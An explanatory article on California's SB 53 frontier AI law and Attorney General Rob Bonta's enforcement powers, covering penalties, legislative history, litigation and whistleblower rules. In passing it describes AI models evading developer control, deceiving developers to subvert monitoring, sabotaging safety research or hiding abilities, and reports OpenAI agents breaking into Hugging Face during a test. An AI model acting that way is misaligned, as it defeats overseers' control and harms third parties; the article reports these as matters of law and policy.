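# Rob Bonta and the enforcement of California's frontier AI law, SB 53

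## What SB 53 requires and why enforcement fell to the Attorney General

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the most advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that build such models must publish basic information about each one and report serious incidents to the state. The largest companies must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A large company that breaks these rules risks a civil penalty, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for one.

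The Attorney General is California's top lawyer and law enforcement official. According to the Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026), the job includes representing the state in the state and federal supreme courts, assisting district attorneys and overseeing state law enforcement. CalMatters' voter guide *Attorney General* (2026) also lists consumer protection and the technology sector. Rob Bonta, a Democrat and former state assemblymember, has held the office since 23 April 2021, according to Ballotpedia's *Rob Bonta*. Newsom appointed him, and voters elected him to a full term in 2022. He won again on 3 November 2026, with 63.6% of the early count to Republican Michael Gates's 36.4%. His current term ends on 4 January 2027. According to State AG Report, the office is limited to two four-year terms, so his next should be his last. Later in November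 2026 he sued OpenAI, but the suit's caption cites two older California laws, not SB 53.

### Which models and companies the Act covers

Summaries of SB 53 disagree about its numbers, mostly because some repeat drafts that legislators later changed. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general-purpose output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company can therefore cross the threshold by further training a model that was below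 it.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has begun training one and intends to use enough computing to reach the threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, so a small lab inside a big corporation has to count the corporation's revenue. A frontier developer that first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large one in 2027.

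### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

Most of the duties refer to catastrophic risk. Under the Act this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries count together. (The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), a briefing for senators, mentions only the deaths.) The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

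- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information a model provides if anyone could find it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices, however large, is not property damage under the Act.

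A critical safety incident is an event that a developer has to report. The Act lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
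- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not apply inside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Deception is the only incident on this list that a developer must report even if it causes no harm. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer has no duty under this list to tell the state, even though the stolen copy might be dangerous for years. Nor must it report a model that escapes control and damages other people's computers, unless the damage amounts to a catastrophic risk coming true. The Act's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider list that also covers interference with model weights that causes property damage.

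### What every frontier developer must do

Some duties bind all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. The most routine is to publish a transparency report on the developer's website before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report need only give the developer's website, a way for people to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output supported, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer can comply by including this information in a system card or model card, the technical document that usually accompanies a release.

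Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk its frontier models pose, or about how it manages that risk, unless the statements were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The law also bars all frontier developers from silencing or punishing safety employees who raise concerns.

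SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that doesn't publish a required transparency report breaks the law without risking a penalty under the Act.

### What only large frontier developers must do

The central duty for large developers is to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. This document has to describe the company's approach to ten matters:

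1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
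6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from tampering and theft;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that all of this happens;
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

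The Act does not set a minimum for any of the ten, so each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that handled the bill, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers define their protocols, publish them, "and then they will have to follow them." A precise promise is thus easier for the Attorney General to enforce than a vague one, which gives a cautious company a reason to keep the wording loose. A company must review its framework at least once a year and may rewrite it. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, but those provisions do not prevent the new version from being weaker.

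Large developers' transparency reports must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments carried out under the framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken to follow the framework. Models used only inside the company need no transparency report, but the developer must send Cal OES a confidential summary of any catastrophic risk assessment for them every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives Cal OES in writing. A large developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is implementing or complying with its framework, subject to the same good-faith exception.

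Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Retention matters for enforcement because the full text still exists if a dispute reaches court.

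### How the Attorney General's role shrank

Before SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener wrote a stricter bill, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of academic experts to advise on frontier models. Wiener drew on their June 2025 report to write SB 53, a narrower bill built around transparency.

Even the narrower bill at first gave the Attorney General many duties. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 16 July, describes a draft in which the Attorney General receives incident reports and can update by regulation the definition of which developers the law covers. The committee's amendments added yearly independent audits from 2030, with a summary of each going to the Attorney General. They also required a report when a model first crossed one of its developer's own danger thresholds.

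Legislators then removed these pieces in stages. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators removed the audits first, while incident reports still went to the Attorney General. The amendments of 5 September moved the reports to Cal OES. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025) of 11 September, presented the narrowing as a response to opponents' concerns.

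| | Draft after the July 2025 amendments | Enacted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for a repeated knowing violation that creates a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | $1 million per violation |
| Minor, unknowing violation | Up to $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first one | Same $1 million ceiling, no period to fix it |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
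| Power over the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |
| Source of catastrophic harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |

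The final law cut the maximum penalty tenfold for the worst repeat offenders but raised it for less serious violations. Under the July tiers, a company that unknowingly published a document late, with no danger to anyone, faced a fine of at most $10,000 and could avoid it by publishing within 30 days. The enacted law allows a penalty of up to $1 million for the same violation, although the amount must depend on severity. Wiener told a hearing that the bill established "a penalty of $1 million per violation", according to a CalMatters transcript, but that figure is a maximum.

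Losing the audits probably hurt the Attorney General's ability to enforce the law more than losing the $10 million tier did. Auditors would have had access to whatever they reasonably needed inside the company. They would have checked whether a developer had substantially complied with its own plan and identified any passage too unclear for anyone to judge compliance. No one now has the job of identifying such passages. The July draft also required developers to describe their plans "in specific detail", a phrase the final text omits. The final text does help the Attorney General by requiring developers to comply with their plans, whereas the July draft required them to write, implement and publish them.

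Bonta's loss of the power to issue regulations matters if the technology changes. The September analysis notes that, as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. Under the July draft, Bonta could have adjusted the definition himself, within limits. Now the Department of Technology sends recommendations to the Legislature each year, the first by 1 January 2027, and the definition can change only if legislators pass a new law.

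It is less clear why incident reports moved from the Attorney General to Cal OES. The committee's September list of ways the bill had narrowed does not include the change. In July, the committee had questioned whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat, but its remedy was to have developers alert law enforcement within 24 hours, and it left ordinary reports with the Attorney General. In September it raised the same doubt about Cal OES, so speed seems a weak explanation. The change means developers must now notify Cal OES of incidents, while the Attorney General has the power to sue.

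Money may have played a part, though no source draws the connection. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, estimated that it would need about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that for eight staff and outside consultants, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (August 2025). The department told legislators that it could not absorb the cost without new funding. The estimate was for the broader July version of the bill, and it probably overstates the cost of the department's remaining work because Cal OES later took over the incident reports. The Senate's floor analysis repeated the estimate after that change. The bill appropriated no money.

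The same Senate document has an up-to-date summary of the bill, but it also prints a statement in which Wiener's office describes an earlier draft. Under that draft, developers would report incidents to the Attorney General, who could also adjust the law's scope. Neither provision is in the law California passed.

### Who supported and opposed the bill

The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labour unions, AI safety organisations and Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, supported it. Anthropic argued that the bill would legally require what it and its main competitors already did, and that without such a law companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The argument is plausible, but it also means Anthropic was endorsing rules it expected to meet easily.

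The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. They called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. They also objected to the revenue threshold because small companies can build dangerous models too. Newsom's own experts had likewise cautioned against thresholds based on the size of the developer. In the bill's findings, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

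The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7. The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The July draft gave the Attorney General alone the power to sue for penalties, and later cuts to the bill left that power in place. Cal OES collects reports but cannot seek penalties under the Act, and the Department of Technology only advises. Cities and counties may not enforce their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk if those rules were adopted since the start of 2025. According to a California Senate press release from Wiener, SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems, so injured people gained no new claim. The Attorney General also kept a role in receiving whistleblowers' disclosures and must publish an anonymised report on them each year from 2027.

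## How a civil action under SB 53 works

The Attorney General's power to seek penalties comes from section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, which is only two sentences long. Under the first sentence, as the California Legislature enacted it, a large frontier developer is liable if it does any of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires;
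- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its frontier AI framework;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

The penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and he must file a civil action and persuade a court rather than issue a fine himself.

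Because the document must be "compliant", a company can be liable even if it publishes on time. A framework that omits one of the ten required topics would not comply, nor would a transparency report with no summary of the risk assessments. A document that covers every required topic but says little about each is harder to challenge, because the Act only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic. A court would have to decide how much detail is enough.

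A company must review its framework every year and keep the unredacted text of its documents for five years, but section 22757.15 lists neither duty among the violations it penalizes. To seek a penalty for a skipped review, the Attorney General would have to show that it falls under one of the section's four headings, most likely because the company's framework promised the review. The penalty does not cover violations of the whistleblower rules, which are in the Labor Code.

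### What the section leaves open

The Act's biggest gap is that it doesn't specify how to count violations. Suppose a company releases a model without a safeguard it promised in its framework, and leaves the model on the market for 90 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million if that counts as one violation, but $90 million if each day counts as a separate one. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, a Fortune report, that penalties could run into millions of dollars depending on severity and duration. The Act mentions severity but not duration, so the Attorney General would have to persuade a court to count violations by the day.

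The Act also doesn't explain how to measure severity. SB 763, a California antitrust law from the same autumn, sponsored by Bonta, gives judges more guidance and also allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Courts can set the amount by factors such as the nature, seriousness and persistence of the misconduct, according to a press release collected with the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). A judge in an SB 53 case would have to work out whether intent, actual harm or the size of the company should affect the penalty. Section 22757.15 does not require the Attorney General to prove that anyone suffered harm or that the company knew it was breaking the law.

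The section also does not specify whether a court can issue an injunction ordering a company to change its conduct, for instance by withdrawing a model until the promised safeguards are in place. The bill's whistleblower chapter expressly lets employees seek injunctions. A company could argue that legislators who included injunctions in one chapter left them out of the other on purpose. The Attorney General could answer that courts must read the Act liberally and that it preserves remedies under other laws. One of those is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's general ban on unlawful business practices, which provides for injunctions. Relying on that law would be safer for him than asking a judge to find an unwritten power in SB 53.

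The maximum penalty is small for the companies it covers. The Act's threshold for a large frontier developer is $500 million in annual revenue, so one maximum penalty is always less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01%, and 100 maximum penalties would total 1%. A single penalty would often cost a company less than delaying a release. A public finding that the company broke its own safety plan may be a better deterrent, because it could matter to customers, investors and courts hearing other cases.

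### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The accusation was about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in early February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating and managing serious risks.

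According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a model has High capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks at scale, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI used three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, a benchmark of flaws in real web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to pass the thresholds on all three. It scored 90% on the web application test, up from its predecessor's 87%. OpenAI regarded passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, since the tests are easier than attacking a defended network. It gave the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out High capability.

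OpenAI applied safeguards meant to stop attackers from misusing the model. The Midas Project's complaint was about a different set, meant to stop the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. As Nolan reported, the group said the framework required these safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release.

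OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify in the report released with the model that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged having no definitive way to measure this. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

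Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a sponsor of the bill, said he had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies.

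When Fortune asked the Attorney General's office about the allegation, a representative said the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including those on AI transparency and safety, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. No lawsuit or penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed by early December 2026, though the office could have investigated without announcing it.

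### What the Attorney General would have had to prove

To win on the framework claim, the Attorney General would first have to show that OpenAI was a large frontier developer, that GPT-5.3-Codex was a frontier model, and that the Preparedness Framework was the plan OpenAI had to follow under the Act. OpenAI probably would not contest these points strongly, since it has said that it complied with SB 53.

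Proving what the framework required on the day of release would be harder. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and the Attorney General could ask a court to read the framework the same way. But a framework is not a contract, and a judge might hesitate to penalise a company for following a reasonable reading of its own words. OpenAI's admission of ambiguity therefore undermines any claim that the framework plainly excused the company, but it also makes a plain breach harder to show.

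If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the case would turn on whether the model had long-range autonomy. The Attorney General could cite the system card, which describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks" and credits it with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons." The company could respond that these are general descriptions, not findings about a technical threshold. The Attorney General could also ask why OpenAI assumed the worst about the model's hacking ability, which it could not rule out, but relied on proxy tests to conclude that the model lacked autonomy. That seems a fair question. Still, he would carry the burden of proof, so real uncertainty about the model's autonomy would favour OpenAI.

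Bonta would then have to prove that the safeguards were missing. The Midas Project could say only that they appeared to be missing, and proof would probably have to come from inside the company. Even if he had won completely, the penalty might have been modest, because nobody quoted in Nolan's report alleged that the release had hurt anyone.

If the system card's explanation materially changed OpenAI's framework, the company had 30 days to publish a new version, but it had nothing more to do if the explanation only clarified the framework. The Act does not require a company to publish a material change before releasing a model under the changed framework, so a company could argue that it had rewritten an inconvenient promise just before a release, as long as it published the new text within 30 days.

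### Good faith and redactions

The good-faith exception covers only sincere and reasonable statements. It does not protect a company that fails to publish a document, fails to report an incident or breaks its framework. If OpenAI had sincerely misread its framework, the exception might have protected its public statement that it was complying, but not the breach itself. Sincerity could still reduce the penalty if the judge treated it as part of the violation's severity.

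If the Attorney General sued over information missing from a document, the company could also argue in its defence that the Act allowed the redaction. He would then have to contest whether the redaction was "necessary", the word the Act uses. Even if the redaction was allowed, the company must still do what the redacted passage promises.

Trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, argues that SB 53's redaction right lowers the risk of claims that the law violates this rule, but also reduces transparency.

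### The First Amendment and xAI v. Bonta

A company could also argue that SB 53 violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The outcome would depend largely on how strictly the court reviewed the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive it.
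- Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- Under the most lenient standard, named after the Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, the state can require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive it.

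The closest AI case is *xAI v. Bonta*. Elon Musk's AI company, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, a separate California law requiring developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment, took its trade secrets and was unconstitutionally vague. It called the law "a trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Bonta responded that AB 2013 required only "factual and commercial information" and did not force companies to give up trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

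On 4 March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued, without deciding whether the law is constitutional. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they could help people compare AI models on the market. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* standard that Bonta preferred, noting that the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising. He thought it too early to decide whether AB 2013 required more than necessary, and Sokhansanj and Arnold report his warning that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

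xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It argued that the only interest the state had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which is not enough to justify compelled speech, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California maintained that transparency for the public was an important government interest. On 18 November 2026 xAI asked the court to reverse Bernal's decision, and as of 28 November the court had not published a ruling, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

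A broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, though a win on narrower grounds might leave SB 53 intact, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that he expected the courts to lean toward the state. But he worried that if companies keep seeking preliminary injunctions, AI laws could go in and out of effect unpredictably.

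A ruling on climate disclosures may be a bigger warning for SB 53 than anything in xAI's case so far. On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had challenged (Stempel, 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). The court let the state require companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. It blocked SB 261, which would have required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks.

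The court treated the emissions figures as facts and the risk reports as opinions. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court reasoned that SB 261 forced companies to predict an uncertain future and make value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject, within a framework set by the state. It applied strict scrutiny and held that the law probably failed that test. The ruling was preliminary, so California can still try to prove its case at trial.

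SB 53 has some of the same weaknesses. A summary of catastrophic risk assessments is also a prediction about an uncertain future, and people disagree about how dangerous AI is. A safety plan may be harder to classify as commercial speech than a summary of training data, because its main purpose is to protect the public, not to help customers choose a product. But SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and methods, and requires it to summarise only assessments it has already carried out. In a 2024 case on social media, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state could make companies disclose their existing policies. The basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's release date and supported languages, look much less vulnerable to challenge than the risk summaries.

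The other grounds for a penalty are probably less vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge. Incident reports go to Cal OES and are exempt from public records requests, so a company makes no public statement by filing one. The ban on misleading statements does not compel a company to say anything. If a court strikes down one part of SB 53, the rest stays in force under its severability clause. A judge who struck down the duty to publish a framework would still have to decide whether the state could penalise a company for violating one it had published voluntarily.

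### Federal preemption and Bonta's opposition to it

SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and the federal government. For incident reporting, Cal OES can designate a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that opts into that standard complies with the state's incident-reporting rules by meeting it, and violates SB 53 if it fails to do so.

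Bonta has repeatedly asked Congress not to preempt state AI laws. In 2025 he sent several letters opposing a proposed 10-year ban on states enforcing AI laws, which Congress rejected in July. When Congress considered adding a preemption provision to the annual defence bill that November, he wrote to it on his own and then joined 35 other attorneys general in a second letter on 25 November. In his office's press release, Bonta said he welcomed federal efforts on AI but that he and his colleagues "must retain the right to protect our residents" in the meantime. His examples were deepfake scams, chatbots that push people towards self-harm, and sexual roleplay with children. These are typical consumer protection concerns, quite different from the catastrophic risks in SB 53, but a broad federal ban could have stopped him from enforcing SB 53 too.

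Congress left the provision out of the defence bill. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order alone cannot override a state statute, so the task force would have to convince a judge that a state law conflicted with the Constitution or existing federal law. By June 2026 a bipartisan group in the House had introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for training data.

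In August 2026 Congress was still deadlocked on AI and the Trump administration was still trying to stop states from acting alone, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wanted states to adopt compatible rules that could later become a national standard. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, hoped for a national law with mandatory safety standards in early 2027, after a new Congress takes office. Such a law could set a minimum and let California enforce stricter rules, or it could preempt SB 53 and end Bonta's power to seek penalties under it.

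## How evidence reaches the Attorney General: whistleblowers, incident reports and subpoenas

To prove a violation like the one alleged over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Attorney General needs evidence from inside the company. An employee can bring it to him, Cal OES can pass on an incident report, or he can issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to hand over documents or testify.

### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

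SB 53's whistleblower rules, in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, protect "covered employees". These are employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, the serious events that developers must report to the state.

It is unclear how many people SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects, and a court may have to decide. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes a broad reading and a narrow one. Under the chapter, a theft of model weights that damages property is a critical safety incident, so the broad reading could include anyone who works on information security. The narrow reading might cover only the safety team, or only its members who deal with catastrophic risks.

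Summaries of the law differ on whether its whistleblower protections cover contractors, because the bill changed. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described protections for both employees and contractors. Legislators then removed contractors, and the enacted text mentions only employees. In September the committee concluded that the bill would not protect outside auditors or red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). The Institute suggests, however, that a court could treat contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts as employees.

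Employees who fall outside the definition are still protected by section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, so a salesperson who learns that the company broke its own framework can tell the Attorney General. When a model is dangerous but the company has broken no law, SB 53 protects only covered employees who report the danger.

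### What employees can report, and to whom

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk from its activities puts public health or safety in specific and substantial danger. The danger can come from any of the developer's foundation models, including those too small to count as frontier models.

The employee can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists and Cal OES, although section 1102.5 lets employees report violations of the law to any government agency.

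Frontier developers may not use policies or contracts to stop covered employees from making these disclosures. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. AIWI counts the case among the influences on SB 53. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year.

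Large frontier developers must run an internal channel through which covered employees can report concerns anonymously. The company must send the reporting employee monthly updates and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone the report accuses. An employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a problem, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes her.

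### What happens if the company retaliates

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for the Attorney General. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even if she had not made the report. A judge can grant a temporary injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the rules, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from reporting. The injunction stays in force during an appeal.

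An employee who wins a whistleblower suit can recover attorney's fees, but SB 53 does not mention back pay or damages. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) expects long court fights over what employees can recover. The Institute believes existing law entitles them to damages. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, 1% of the maximum penalty for failing to follow a safety framework.

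### Does the law protect too few people?

Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, objects that SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work doesn't directly address critical safety incidents. She also considers the Act's threshold for catastrophic risk far too high for a whistleblower law. New York, by comparison, protects employees who report a significant danger to even one person, according to the Institute. Luskin prefers the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would set no minimum number of deaths.

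In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch worry most about the law's omission of outside evaluators. Evaluators lack the company's incentive to play down a problem, but a non-disclosure agreement can stop them from reporting it to a regulator.

Before the bill passed, the industry groups that wanted it amended argued that California already had strong whistleblower laws and that a special standard for one industry would cause confusion. They added that researchers often disagree about what is dangerous, while existing law gives employees the clearer test of whether someone broke the law. The Institute is critical of the Act but sees one advantage in the Act's narrow definition, since the people responsible for handling incidents are likely to make better-informed reports.

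The industry's reply is fairly convincing for penalty cases, because the Attorney General needs evidence of violations and any employee can report those. It is less convincing for early warnings about dangerous models whose developers have broken no rule. The general law doesn't protect contractors either, though AI companies often rely on them for red-teaming and safety evaluations.

### Incident reports to Cal OES

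A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, in the version its legislature passed in 2025, allowed only 72 hours for ordinary reports.

The report to Cal OES has four parts: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Industry groups complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, but the Act lets it amend the report later. Members of the public can report incidents too, but Cal OES is required to review only developers' reports.

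Cal OES has no duty to tell the Attorney General about any of this. It "may" send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", which presumably include the Attorney General's department. The Attorney General may send reports to the same recipients. Before doing so, either office must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

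The provision on sharing does not mention the summaries that large developers send Cal OES about catastrophic risks from internal use. Cal OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. A company that stopped sending them could face a penalty, but the Attorney General might never find out unless Cal OES told him.

California's public records law does not apply to incident reports, the internal-use summaries or covered employees' disclosures. Legislators feared that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. As a result, a watchdog can't request an incident report and check it the way the Midas Project checked OpenAI's framework.

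Incident reports are also weak as evidence because a company that illegally hides an incident files no report. Many serious events also fall outside the Act's definition of an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. OpenAI and outside investigators made the details public instead. The Institute for Law & AI found that three of the Act's four kinds of incident clearly did not fit the hack, and that the fourth, a model deceiving its developer, was a possible but doubtful fit.

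Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener considers the gap a mistake. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, urged California to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

### Investigative subpoenas

The Attorney General can seek evidence himself. SB 53 has no subpoena provision, but a much older law, *Government Code section 11180* (Public.Law), lets the head of any state department investigate matters within the department's jurisdiction. The Attorney General heads the Department of Justice, and only he can sue for SB 53's penalties, so investigating violations should fall within his jurisdiction. *Government Code section 11181* (Public.Law) lets him subpoena documents and witnesses and send written questions. Bonta has already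 served a subpoena on OpenAI.

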